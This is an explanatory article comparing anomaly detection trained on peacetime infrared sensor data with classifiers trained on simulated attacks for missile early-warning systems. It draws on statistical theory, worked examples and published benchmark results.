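# Training missile warning systems without attack data: anomaly detection on peacetime sensor data compared with classification of simulated attacks

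## How missile warning works and what its sensors record in peacetime

A missile early warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects ballistic missiles soon after launch and warns a government of a possible attack. The United States, Russia and China each operate one, and none of these systems has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. A machine-learning detector, a program that learns from past examples how to recognise something, therefore has no real examples of a nuclear attack to learn from. Its designers do have decades of recordings from days when no such attack took place.

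Computers do much of the sorting because time is short. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) put the flight time of an intercontinental ballistic missile at about 30 minutes and noted that a submarine-launched missile could arrive sooner.

### From a hot spot to a command post

When a large rocket lifts off, its exhaust radiates strongly in the infrared, and a satellite about 36,000 kilometres up, in an orbit that keeps it above the same part of the globe, records a hot spot. The American Defense Support Program satellites, first launched in 1970, spun as they orbited and swept the Earth's surface about six times a minute, according to *Space Force Just Retired the Satellites That Watched for World War III* (Rabie, 2026), so they recorded a new point for a launch about every ten seconds. Their successors, the satellites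 of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), carry one sensor that scans the Earth continuously and another that points at chosen areas, with faster return visits and higher sensitivity. The U.S. Space Force says both sensors send raw data to the ground, which makes ground software the natural place for a learned detector.

A single hot spot is weak evidence of a launch, since a fire or a patch of sunlit cloud can produce one too. The software looks for spots in successive images that could belong to one moving object and joins them into a track, which is a series of positions and brightnesses over time. Unlike a forest fire, which stays in place, a rocket climbs and accelerates, and its plume changes as the air thins and as stages burn out. The infrared track is brief because a ballistic missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes, after which the missile coasts and is too cool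 for these sensors to follow.

In 1980, according to Senators Hart and Goldwater, the satellites triggered the warning process when an infrared signature resembled those recorded from Soviet missiles. Matching new observations against recorded launches is therefore much older than machine learning in this field. Even then, other things in the atmosphere and on the ground gave similar readings, and the senators called the balance between missing a launch and swamping the system "a continuing problem".

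A track that passes this sorting goes to a crew. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive for the US units that run the sensors, places the main control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, under the 2nd Space Warning Squadron. The squadron must ensure that warning data are analysed and validated before they are passed on. Its reports go to the missile warning centres of US Space Command and to the command centre of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence organisation. Those centres supply processed warnings and threat assessments to the US President, the Canadian Prime Minister and military commanders.

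The most detailed public account of the decisions people along this chain must make is SI 534-16, an instruction that US Strategic Command issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, the institute's director, Peter Hayes (2026), warns that newer orders may have superseded the instruction and that the computing has probably changed, but he judges that the basic design still holds.

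Strategic Command divided missile warning into three steps. *Detection* means picking out events such as missile launches or nuclear explosions from noise (aurora, solar glare, interference) and from known satellites. *Discrimination* means identifying which of those events threaten US interests, based on their direction, location or other features. *Notification* means passing the results to command centres, by computer link or voice, in enough detail to act on. Strategic Command conceded that every step produces some anomalous reports, and that operators can adjust the rate of these reports but not reduce it to zero.

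Detecting a launch requires information about what launches look like, while discrimination requires information about where the missile is going, because the same missile from the same pad can be harmless on one heading and alarming on another. The launch classes in SI 534-16 reflect this difference. A *missile threat* is any missile event that might endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, allies or national security interests. A *non-threat missile event* is one that does not meet that definition. A *domestic missile event* is a planned American or Canadian launch, a scheduled foreign launch from either country's test ranges, or the controlled return of a domestic crewed spacecraft. Strategic Command further sorted domestic and cooperative launches by how likely its sensors were to detect them, down to small research rockets,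 whose detection was possible but not expected.

None of these definitions depends on the warhead, which infrared sensors cannot observe. A conventional missile aimed at an American base in the Gulf and a nuclear missile aimed at Nebraska would both count as missile threats. An archive labelled this way would provide many "threats" for training a model but no examples of a nuclear attack.

Before commanders treat a report as a strategic attack, they look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, while ground radars bounce radio waves off its body. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a plume to an infrared detector, but it returns no radar echo. Space Operations Command writes that the infrared satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Strategic Command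 measured its warning coverage by its ability to detect land-based and submarine-launched missiles with both kinds of sensor.

In the sequence Hart and Goldwater describe, satellites detect all the missiles shortly after launch, coastal radars detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. Early in an intercontinental attack, infrared satellite data are therefore the only warning data available. A better detector for satellite data would matter most in that interval, when nobody can yet check its output against radar.

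In 1980, the US assessed possible missile attacks through three levels of conference. Duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference to judge an odd reading. In 1979 they held 78 of these over detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, but none had been held by October 1980.

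### The systems now in service

The Defense Support Program ended in 2026, and the Space Force moved the program's last two satellites into a graveyard orbit that September (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). SBIRS, whose satellites the military began launching in 2011, is now the main missile warning system. Its sixth and last satellite entered service in 2023, according to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, and further SBIRS sensors travel in elongated orbits. The next generation of infrared satellites is still in development, as is a separate set in medium orbits that the Space Force wants for tracking manoeuvring hypersonic missiles.

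The ground software is changing too. In September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron, also at Buckley, accepted a new data-processing package for FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Space Operations Command expects FORGE to handle data from SBIRS and its successor satellites. Space Systems Command says FORGE has four parts: an underlying software framework, the processing applications, satellite command and control, and relay ground stations. The company SciTec supplies the processing applications. SciTec (2025) announced that its software uses "AI/ML throughout the stack", which it says makes the system more sensitive, so that it detects fainter threats sooner and follows them for longer.

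That is a developer's press statement, and it does not specify which tasks the models perform, how the company trained them or how often they err. Under the 2022 directive, the 11th squadron tries out experimental applications, while the 2nd runs the main control station. The 11th was also the first unit in the command to use FORGE, so its acceptance of the software does not show that a learned model already screens the strategic warnings that reach NORAD.

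Less is public about the Russian and Chinese systems. Since 2015, Russia has been replacing its Soviet-era warning satellites with a series called EKS, and since 2017, China has launched infrared warning satellites known as Huoyan-1.

### What peacetime data contain

In missile warning, "peacetime" means every day without a nuclear attack, including days of heavy conventional war, so the recordings contain many missiles.

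Most of what the sensors record in peacetime is background. SI 534-16 lists aurora, solar glare and interference. Forest fires and volcanic eruptions appear clearly enough that civilian agencies use the satellites to study them. Hayes notes that the early American satellites also detected Soviet Backfire bombers, and that the military set up a special project to exploit those recordings. Sunlight on high clouds set off a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Software turns some of this background into false tracks, and Space Systems Command has cited about 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

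The satellites regularly report space launches, as Combs explains in *Distinguished Defense Support Program Satellite Retires From USSF*, and they also record missile tests and military exercises. Many of these launches are announced in advance or confirmed afterwards, which makes the recordings valuable for machine learning because they can be labelled reliably.

The other launches in the archive come from conventional wars. American satellites detected Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. On 1 October 2024 Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* describes as the largest ballistic missile attack in history at the time. Hayes puts the typical count at 6 to 20 missiles during an uneventful shift at Buckley and at hundreds in a day during wars such as the one between the United States and Iran, which was in progress when he wrote in July 2026.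 A missile launch is therefore an ordinary event to a crew at Buckley. It would also be ordinary to a model trained on the whole archive, so the model's anomaly detection would have to rely on something other than the presence of a missile.

Peacetime records contain no nuclear attack, and above all no large salvo of long-range missiles. Iran's 200 missiles flew from one country to another within a single region. An all-out nuclear attack on the United States could involve hundreds of intercontinental missiles from scattered silo fields, together with missiles from submarines, all launched within minutes of each other. The closest peacetime examples are tiny. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the Americans held a threat assessment conference because the projected danger area of one of them looked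 unusual. Each missile in a real attack might, by itself, resemble a test launch that the sensors have recorded many times, but the number of missiles, their timing and their headings would be new. Statisticians use the term "collective anomaly" for a group of individually ordinary events that are unusual in combination.

The archive also has no recordings from a nuclear war, so a model cannot learn from it what its inputs would look like while nuclear explosions disturb radio signals. The Space Force maintains a separate control station designed to keep working under those conditions. A real attack could also be small, and the record of a single missile on a threatening course might differ from that of a test only in the missile's heading.

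### The vocabulary of machine learning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its input here might be a track, written as a list of measurements such as brightness, speed, heading and how each changes between scans. In *training*, a computer adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. A *classifier* is a model trained on examples with labels, such as "rocket" and "fire", to assign one of those labels to each new case.

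Detectors of this kind usually produce a *score*, a single number that is higher for data the model rates as more alarming. People choose the *threshold*, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Suppose that in one month the sensors record 100 rocket launches and 10,000 harmless tracks, and that 95 of the launches and 20 of the harmless tracks score above the threshold. The *detection rate*, the share of real events that raise an alarm, is then 95%. The *false-alarm rate* is 0.2% as a share of harmless tracks, or 20 a month as a count over time. Both usages are common, but the percentage can make the same number of false alarms seem less serious.

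Lowering the threshold catches more launches but also lets in more harmless tracks, so that perhaps 99 launches and 300 harmless tracks now trigger an alarm. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and nothing in the model determines that. The American military has in effect chosen two settings for data from the same satellites. For short-range missiles in a war zone, where troops have little time to take cover, SI 534-16 calls for the fastest possible report and accepts more false ones, a policy known as "assured warning". For strategic warning, where a false report could contribute to a nuclear war, it requires unambiguous reports.

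Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using *AUROC* ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive (a real event of interest) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. If three launches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four fires score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve possible pairs of a launch and a fire. The launch scores higher in all of them except the pair with the launch at 0.4 and the fire at 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce far more false alarms than a warning centre could tolerate, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still perform badly at the strict thresholds that matter for nuclear warning.

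Researchers can measure a false-alarm rate directly on peacetime data, which are abundant. Measuring a detection rate requires examples of real attacks, and none exist for nuclear attack. Researchers must therefore estimate that rate from simulated attacks or from substitutes such as test launches, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely these resemble a real attack.

Designers can train a warning system without real attack data in two main ways. An *anomaly detector* trains only on peacetime data and raises an alarm when a new observation differs enough from that data. An *attack classifier* trains on both peacetime data and simulated attacks, and raises an alarm when a new observation resembles the simulated attacks sufficiently more than the peacetime data.

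## The mathematics: two answers to what an alarm is compared against

Both kinds of model learn what peacetime looks like from the same recordings, and both compare how well an observation fits peacetime with how well it fits an alternative. They use different alternatives because no recordings of a nuclear attack exist.

### The likelihood ratio

Let x stand for one observation. It may describe a single track, using *features* such as brightness and speed, or a longer period, using features such as the number of launches in the past ten minutes. Only a feature like the launch count could reveal a collective anomaly.

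The *density* of peacetime data at a point x, written h1(x), is the share of peacetime observations that fall in a small region around x, divided by the size of the region. The density of attack data at the same point is h2(x), and the *likelihood ratio* is h1(x)/h2(x). If 2 in every 10,000 peacetime tracks fall within some narrow band of brightness and speed, and 300 in every 10,000 attack tracks do, the ratio in that band is 2/300, or 1/150. A track in that band is 150 times as probable under an attack as in peacetime. The ratio alone does not give the probability that an attack is under way, which also depends on how rare attacks are.

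In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no score can beat this ratio when both densities are exactly right. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that, among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, the rule that raises an alarm whenever h1(x)/h2(x) falls below a threshold has the highest detection rate. Adding a small region of observations to the set that triggers an alarm increases false alarms in proportion to h1 there and detections in proportion to h2, so h1/h2 measures the false alarms added per detection. Adding the regions with the lowest ratio first, until the false-alarm rate reaches its limit, therefore gives the most detections.

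Using the lemma doesn't require a formula for either density. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of peacetime and attack examples, its ideal output at x is h2(x)/(h1(x) + h2(x)), so an output of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 that x came from the attack examples. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026), a review of search methods in particle physics, gives this as the reason why a well-trained classifier comes close to the best possible test, provided that someone has first specified the signal completely.

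Designers can set the threshold for either kind of model using peacetime recordings held out of training, so that, say, one harmless track in a thousand triggers an alarm. They can then compare the two at the same false-alarm rate.

### What stands in for the missing attacks

An attack classifier uses the density of simulated attacks as h2. The lemma then guarantees the best possible test only for attacks that follow the simulation, not for real attacks that differ from it.

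An anomaly detector in effect sets h2 to a constant. Dividing h1 by a constant doesn't change the ranking of observations, so the detector raises an alarm wherever h1 is low. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) defines an observation x as anomalous when h1(x) is no higher than some level ρ. The observations with h1(x) above ρ form a *density level set*, much like the land above a given contour line on a map. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) restates this result as a special case of the likelihood-ratio test, which becomes a test of whether x lies inside the level set when h2 = 1 everywhere.

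The constant describes an attack that is equally likely to produce any combination of measurements within the permitted range, including combinations that no missile could produce. Steinwart and colleagues showed that designers can build an anomaly detector by generating data for this hypothetical attack. The designers scatter artificial points evenly over the range of possible measurements, label them as a second class, and train an ordinary classifier to separate them from the real data. As the classifier's error approaches the lowest achievable value, the region that it assigns to real data approaches the density level set.

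Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, used this method on network traffic. Their artificial points serve only as a contrast from which the classifier can learn where normal data end, and they stressed that the points are not imitations of attacks. An anomaly detector can therefore contain a classifier. Whether such a system counts as an anomaly detector or an attack classifier depends on where its second class of examples came from.

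### An example with one feature

Suppose a model uses a single feature, z, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a track's brightness to the peacetime median, and that z in peacetime follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Real sensor data are less tidy, but this case allows exact answers. The designers permit a false-alarm rate of 0.001, or one false alarm per thousand harmless tracks.

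The anomaly detector raises an alarm in both tails of the bell curve, where the curve is lowest. Each tail gets half of the permitted false-alarm rate, or 0.0005, which puts the thresholds at −3.29 and +3.29.

For the attack classifier, the designers simulate attacks whose z has the same spread but a mean of +4, so a typical attack is about 55 times as bright as the median track. The likelihood ratio of peacetime to attack is then exp(8 − 4z). This ratio falls steadily as z rises, so the classifier raises alarms only for unusually bright tracks. All the permitted false alarms are therefore in the upper tail, which puts the threshold at z = 3.09.

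If the real attack matches the simulation, the classifier detects it 82% of the time, which is the share of a bell curve centered on +4 that lies above the threshold of 3.09. The anomaly detector has to use a slightly higher threshold, 3.29, and detects 76%. The table gives the share of tracks that would raise an alarm in this case and four others, each with a standard deviation of 1. A *novel attack* is unlike anything in the training data, real or simulated, and a *benign novelty* is a harmless event that is also unlike anything in that data.

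| What happens | Mean of z | Anomaly detector | Attack classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack as simulated | +4 | 76% | 82% |
| Novel attack, far dimmer than usual | −4 | 76% | less than one in a trillion |
| Attack inside the usual range | +1 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Benign novelty, far dimmer than usual | −4 | 76% | less than one in a trillion |
| Harmless event that resembles the simulation | +4 | 76% | 82% |

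When the simulation is right, the classifier does modestly better, missing 18% of attacks compared with the anomaly detector's 24%. When the attack departs from peacetime in the opposite direction, the classifier is useless. Neither model detects many attacks at +1, because most such tracks have a brightness that is also common in peacetime. No choice of h2 can fix that at this false-alarm rate, so the designers would need another feature.

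The rows for the novel attack and the dim benign novelty are identical because both events produce the same values of z, so a model that receives only z cannot tell them apart. The same property that lets an anomaly detector catch unforeseen attacks therefore also makes it raise alarms over harmless surprises. The last row shows a different kind of false alarm, which the classifier raises when a harmless event happens to resemble the simulated attacks.

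The classifier's threshold of 3.09 comes from the permitted false-alarm rate and does not depend on the figure of +4, so simulating attacks at +2 or +6 with the same spread would have produced the same rule. As long as the spread stays the same, this rule is the best possible for every attack brighter than peacetime, including those that nobody simulated. It is weak against attacks dimmer than peacetime, the only other direction in which a one-dimensional reading can change.

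No single rule is best in both cases. The best test for +4 almost never detects −4, and vice versa. Particle physicists face the same difficulty when they search for a particle of unknown mass. Carzon, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Focusing Statistical Power for Searches and Measurements in Particle Physics* that choosing a test statistic also determines how detection power varies across the possibilities, whether or not that was intended.

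### Rare in peacetime, rarer in the simulation

The classifier wrongly rates a track at z = −4 as overwhelmingly normal. Only about 3 peacetime tracks in 100,000 have a z below −4, which is a reason to treat such a track as at least doubtful. But the classifier's rating depends on the likelihood ratio, which is exp(24) at −4, so the track is about 26 billion times as probable under the peacetime density as under the simulated one.

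Lau and colleagues call this the "false negative modeling" problem and illustrate it with blood pressure. Suppose a classifier trains on healthy patients and on sick patients who all have high blood pressure, and a new patient has dangerously low pressure. Few healthy patients have such a reading, but even fewer of the sick patients in the training data do, so the ratio h1/h2 is very large and the classifier labels the patient healthy. The error comes from how the model defines an illness, or in missile warning an attack, and collecting more of the same data would not remove it.

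The problem can arise even when the simulated attacks deviate in the right direction. Suppose the designers in the missile example are overconfident and simulate attacks with a mean of +4 but a standard deviation of only 0.5. At the same false-alarm rate, the best test for these attacks raises an alarm only when z lies between about 3.1 and 7.6. A track at +9 is far brighter than anything in a lifetime of peacetime recordings, but the test raises no alarm because such a track is about 6,700 times more likely under the peacetime distribution than under the simulated attack distribution. When a simulation covers too little variety, the test can therefore treat the most extreme observations as the strongest evidence of peacetime.

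These figures assume exact densities. A trained model estimates the ratio from examples, and where it has no examples from either class, it extrapolates, so its estimate may be too high or too low. Results from computer security still suggest that the danger is real. Lau and colleagues trained a classifier on normal network traffic plus one kind of attack and tested it on other kinds. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score, on average, the share of attacks in the test data. The classifier scored 0.345 on denial-of-service attacks, against 0.431 for guessing, and 0.180 on probing attacks, against 0.197. On the whole, it ranked these unfamiliar attacks as more normal than normal traffic. It did much better on remote-access attacks, scoring 0.543 against 0.218, so a classifier's performance on one unfamiliar kind of attack does not reliably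 predict its performance on another.

Their remedy is to mix evenly scattered random points into the attack class, which keeps h2 from ever falling close to zero.

### A constant is an assumption too

An anomaly detector implicitly assumes that attacks are equally likely to produce any possible sensor reading, and what "equally likely" means depends on how the designers measure those readings.

The example above used the logarithm of brightness, z. Suppose a second team feeds its anomaly detector the brightness itself, y = exp(z), from the same sensor and the same recordings. The two features carry the same information, since each can be computed from the other, but their densities differ. Taking the exponential squeezes dim tracks together and spreads bright ones apart, so the density rises at the dim end and falls at the bright end. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the second team's detector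 flags the lowest densities, which lie where z is above 3.09 or below −5.09. It catches 82% of attacks at +4, as many as the classifier, but only 14% of those at −4, where the first team's detector caught 76%. Neither team meant its choice of feature to be an assumption about whether attacks are bright or dim.

Changing units, such as from kilometres to miles, multiplies every density by the same number and so leaves the ranking of observations unchanged. Transformations that stretch some parts of the scale more than others can change the ranking, and they are routine in data processing. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on simulated particle collisions. They trained a density model to find the 1% most unusual collisions, first using the masses of two sprays of particles and then using their logarithms.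 The two selections agreed on only about 20% of the collisions.

They also tried the extreme case of replacing a normally distributed feature with its percentile rank. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 by definition, so no value is rarer than any other, and both anomaly detectors they tested lost the ability to find the signal. A classifier that compared two samples performed the same before and after the change, because stretching a scale multiplies h1 and h2 by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in the ratio. It does not cancel in an anomaly detector, because the designers set h2 to a constant whichever features they choose. The two teams in the brightness example were therefore using different descriptions of an attack, although both wrote h2 as "constant".

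Better estimates of h1 would not help. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that even if a model has learned the peacetime density without error, some re-expression of the features that loses no information can give the observations practically any ranking. The paper also includes an artificial image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them in shades of black, with a few white pixels and even fewer in one particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a human viewer, but the density method treats them as normal and singles out the grey ones. Although the white pixels are few, they share almost exactly the same colour, so their density is as high as that of the black pixels.

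Something similar could happen with missile data. A handful of test launches a year from one pad on one heading would form a dense cluster, and an anomaly detector might rate them as normal. Forest fires are far more common but vary in brightness, size and location, so an individual fire could lie in a region of lower density than a test launch. Whether that is good depends on the detector's purpose, which does not affect the density.

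Le Lan and Dinh conclude that designers should state their prior knowledge explicitly, for example by writing down a density for the anomalies and using a ratio. Fifteen years earlier, Steinwart and colleagues had made the related point that the definition of an anomaly depends on the reference distribution as much as on the threshold, and that many popular algorithms implicitly assume an even spread. Other people can inspect and criticise the simulation that contains an attack classifier's assumption, but a reviewer might not think to look for an anomaly detector's equivalent assumption in the list of features and the code that prepares them.

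### What each extra feature costs

With one feature, an anomaly detector's detection rate was only slightly lower, at 76% instead of 82%. Warning data have many features, and the comparison changes considerably as the number of features grows.

Suppose the system monitors 20 features that, in peacetime, are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution. The attack shifts one of them by 4, as before, and leaves the other 19 unchanged. The density of peacetime data now depends only on the distance from the centre, so the anomaly detector uses a chi-squared test, which adds up the squares of all 20 features and raises an alarm when the sum is too large.

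With 20 features, the sum averages 20 in peacetime and fluctuates enough that holding false alarms to one in a thousand requires a threshold of 45.3. The attack adds 16 to the average, raising it to 36, which is still well below the threshold. With a single feature, the same attack raises the average of z² from 1 to 17, well above the corresponding threshold of 10.8. The detection rate falls from 76% with one feature to 17.5% with 20, and would be about 3% with 100.

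A perfectly trained attack classifier still detects 82%. Its simulated attacks differ from peacetime in only one feature, so the other 19 features cancel out of the likelihood ratio and contribute no noise. A real classifier trained on limited data would lose some of this advantage.

The same cancellation makes the classifier fail on other attacks. A novel attack that shifts one of the 19 neglected features by 4 has no effect on the classifier's score, so the classifier raises an alarm on 0.1% of such attacks, exactly its false-alarm rate. The anomaly detector catches 17.5%, which is 175 times as many, though neither rate would satisfy a warning centre.

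With 20 features, an attack would have to lie about 5.9 standard deviations from normal, instead of 4, for the anomaly detector to return to 76% detection. In *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, Janssen (2003) showed that for tests designed to do as well as possible in their worst direction, this distance increases with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, which here are the features. When the number of features is large, monitoring sixteen times as many therefore roughly doubles how far an attack must lie from normal to be reliably detected.

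No anomaly detector can avoid the loss, even one cleverer than a sum of squares. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proved this by setting a ceiling, for normally distributed data of this kind, on the total sensitivity that any test can have across independent directions. Suppose a subtler attack shifts a single feature by 2. A test that checks only that feature, in the direction of the shift, detects 13.8% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.001. Under Janssen's ceiling, no test can do that well for more than two features at once. A test that is equally sensitive to all 20 features can detect at most 5.3%, whatever its design and however much training data it has.

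A detector designed to detect any deviation is therefore less sensitive to each one. A designer can choose which deviations the detector is most sensitive to, but can increase its total sensitivity only by accepting more false alarms or finding features in which attacks stand out more.

Results from particle physics show how much sensitivity a search can lose when its methods are not trained on the signal it is looking for. Amram and colleagues describe a recent search for new particles by the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, in which physicists tested several anomaly-detection methods on about 20 kinds of simulated signal. For some signals, the methods made the search up to six times as sensitive as one with no anomaly selection. They were generally worse by a factor of two or more than classifiers trained on the signal being tested, and for several difficult signals none of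 them helped. The physicists trained and tested those classifiers on the same signal, which is equivalent to having a correct simulation of an attack. A missile-warning classifier could not count on that, and if a real attack differed from its simulation, the gap could shrink or reverse.

Janssen advises statisticians to find out which deviations their tests detect best and to choose a test based on which deviations they know are likely. That is a reason to limit an anomaly detector in missile warning to a few features in which an attack could plausibly differ from peacetime. In the example above, cutting the list from 20 features to one raises the detection rate from 17.5% to 76% if the remaining feature is the one the attack changes. If the attack changes one of the removed features, the detection rate drops to 0.1%.

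## Learning normal activity from peacetime data

Designers of an anomaly detector for missile warning first decide how to describe a track. A workable description includes brightness over time, position, heading, burn duration and speed. Some of these are still incomplete when a warning would be useful. For example, nobody knows a missile's burn duration until its engine stops, so the model has to use the time burned so far and compare a 60-second-old track with peacetime tracks as they were at 60 seconds.

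Estimates of speed and heading also depend on how many satellites can see the missile, because a single satellite measures the direction of a hot spot but not its distance. According to Hayes, Strategic Command gave an area its top coverage rating for regional missile warning only if two satellites could view all of it. Designers should therefore give the model the number of satellites that contributed to each track as an input. Otherwise it could score the rougher measurements from one satellite as unusual behaviour.

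Once the designers have fitted the model to recorded tracks and set its threshold, the software recalculates a track's score whenever a satellite adds a reading.

### Comparing a track with others from the same conditions

For missile warning, an anomaly detector is better based on p(x | context), the density of x among peacetime tracks recorded under similar conditions, than on the overall peacetime density, p(x). The context is the time of day, sun angle, season, location and any announced launches.

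Suppose half of all tracks come from sunlit cloud and half from the night side of the Earth. The logarithm of brightness averages 4 in sunlight and 0 at night, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A night-time track with a value of 4 is ordinary under p(x), because 4 is the average for the sunlit half of the archive. Under p(x | night), it is four standard deviations above the average, and only about 6 night-time tracks in 100,000 are that far from the average in either direction.

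*Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the gain with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the data into variance within contexts and variance between them. In the brightness example, the variance is 1 within each context and 4 between contexts, so a detector that uses context has to tolerate a variance of only 1 rather than the total of 5.

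If the context were instead added to the list of features, the detector would flag ordinary tracks recorded under rare conditions, such as on the few days a year when the sun stands at an unusual angle. It would be using the joint density p(x, context), which equals p(x | context) multiplied by the density of the context and is therefore low whenever the conditions are rare.

Operational algorithms for detecting wildfires from satellites already compare infrared emission with statistics of the local background, then apply fixed rules to reject sun glint and hot surfaces (*On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints*, 2026).

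King and colleagues trained the same kind of network with and without a context feature on eight datasets from civilian fields such as banking and network security. Adding the feature raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.797, but about three-quarters of the net gain came from one small dataset on solar flares. The feature improved results on four datasets, made no difference on two and worsened them on two.

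Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for methods that use context in *Flow-CAD*, where they planted anomalies in 20 tables of real data and ranked 14 methods by area under the precision-recall curve. Their own context-based method had an average rank of 1.9 (1 is best), a Gaussian mixture conditioned on context averaged 4.1, and the best method that ignored context averaged 6.35. The test favoured context, because they planted each anomaly by shifting a row's measurements and leaving its context unchanged. Even so, one context-based method averaged 11.9, close to the bottom.

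Designers also have to decide which variables are context and which are behaviour, because a conditional model does not treat an unusual context as suspicious. The type of surface under a track is context, because desert and ocean look different in infrared, but the launch point is behaviour, because a launch from an empty stretch of ocean should score as unusual. The system should treat a launch as announced only if its pad, time and heading all match the notice, because an attacker could otherwise pass off a missile as a scheduled space launch.

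Splitting the archive by too many context features leaves too little data for each combination. Dividing it by 24 hours, 10 sun angles, 4 seasons and 100 regions gives 96,000 combinations, so a million recorded tracks would leave about ten for each. King and colleagues used one context feature at a time partly for this reason. Li and colleagues instead trained a single network that takes the context as an input, which lets similar conditions share data. Such a network still has to extrapolate to conditions that the archive barely covers.

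### Four families of detector

Anomaly detectors differ in how they measure departures from normal activity. The table describes four families, each of which can also take context as an input.

| Family | What training minimises on peacetime data | Score of a new track | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density model | Average of −log p(x) | −log p(x) | Gives some anomalies a high density |
| One-class boundary | Size of a region that holds nearly all tracks | Distance outside the boundary or from a learned centre | Maps every track to the same point, or draws the boundary too loosely |
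| Autoencoder | Squared difference between each track and its reconstruction | The same difference | Reconstructs anomalies accurately |
| Forecasting model | Squared difference between each reading and its prediction | The same difference | Adapts to an anomaly that lasts |

A Gaussian mixture is a density model that describes p(x) as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, one of which might correspond to forest fires and another to aircraft. A newer density model, the normalizing flow, uses a neural network to transform the data reversibly into a single bell curve, so the model's density can be calculated exactly at any point. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained 14 methods on only the normal rows of 47 public datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, at 0.858. They tuned every method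 to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies. Designers who have no real attacks to tune on can expect lower figures.

Density models do much worse on images than on tables. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which a flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles scored photographs of house numbers. When a house number was paired with an animal or vehicle, the flow rated the house number as more normal about 94% of the time (AUROC 0.064). They attribute the difference between images and tables to the number of features, which is usually below 100 in the tables but 3,072 in even these small images, and to the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels. This is a reason to give a density model a short list of track features instead of raw infrared images.

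A density model can also fail to flag data that are too regular, as falsified sensor data might be. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that typical observations have a lower density than the peak, so an anomaly near the peak can score as more normal than real data. If peacetime tracks have 20 independent features that each follow the standard normal distribution, a track with every feature exactly average has the highest possible density. Yet only about one peacetime track in nine million would be close enough to average for its squared features to sum to less than 2.

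**One-class boundaries.** A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data, and designers set the maximum share of training tracks that may fall outside it. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a neural network φ to map peacetime tracks close to a centre c. *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) gives the score for an input x as ‖φ(x) − c‖², its squared distance from c after mapping. If the network can map every input to c, it achieves zero training error but gives an attack the same score as a cloud, so designers have to restrict the network to prevent this. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Deep SVDD averaged 0.769 and the one-class SVM 0.656.

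An autoencoder compresses each track into a few numbers and then reconstructs the track from them. Designers train it only on peacetime data, expecting it to reconstruct anything else badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that it can reconstruct anomalies well, even when the training data contain none. In the paper's simplest example, all normal points lie on the diagonal of a graph, where the two coordinates are equal. The network needs to store only one number per point, and it can perfectly reconstruct any other point on the diagonal, however far away. If brightness and speed always rose together in peacetime, a missile with both at a hundred times the usual level could score as normal.

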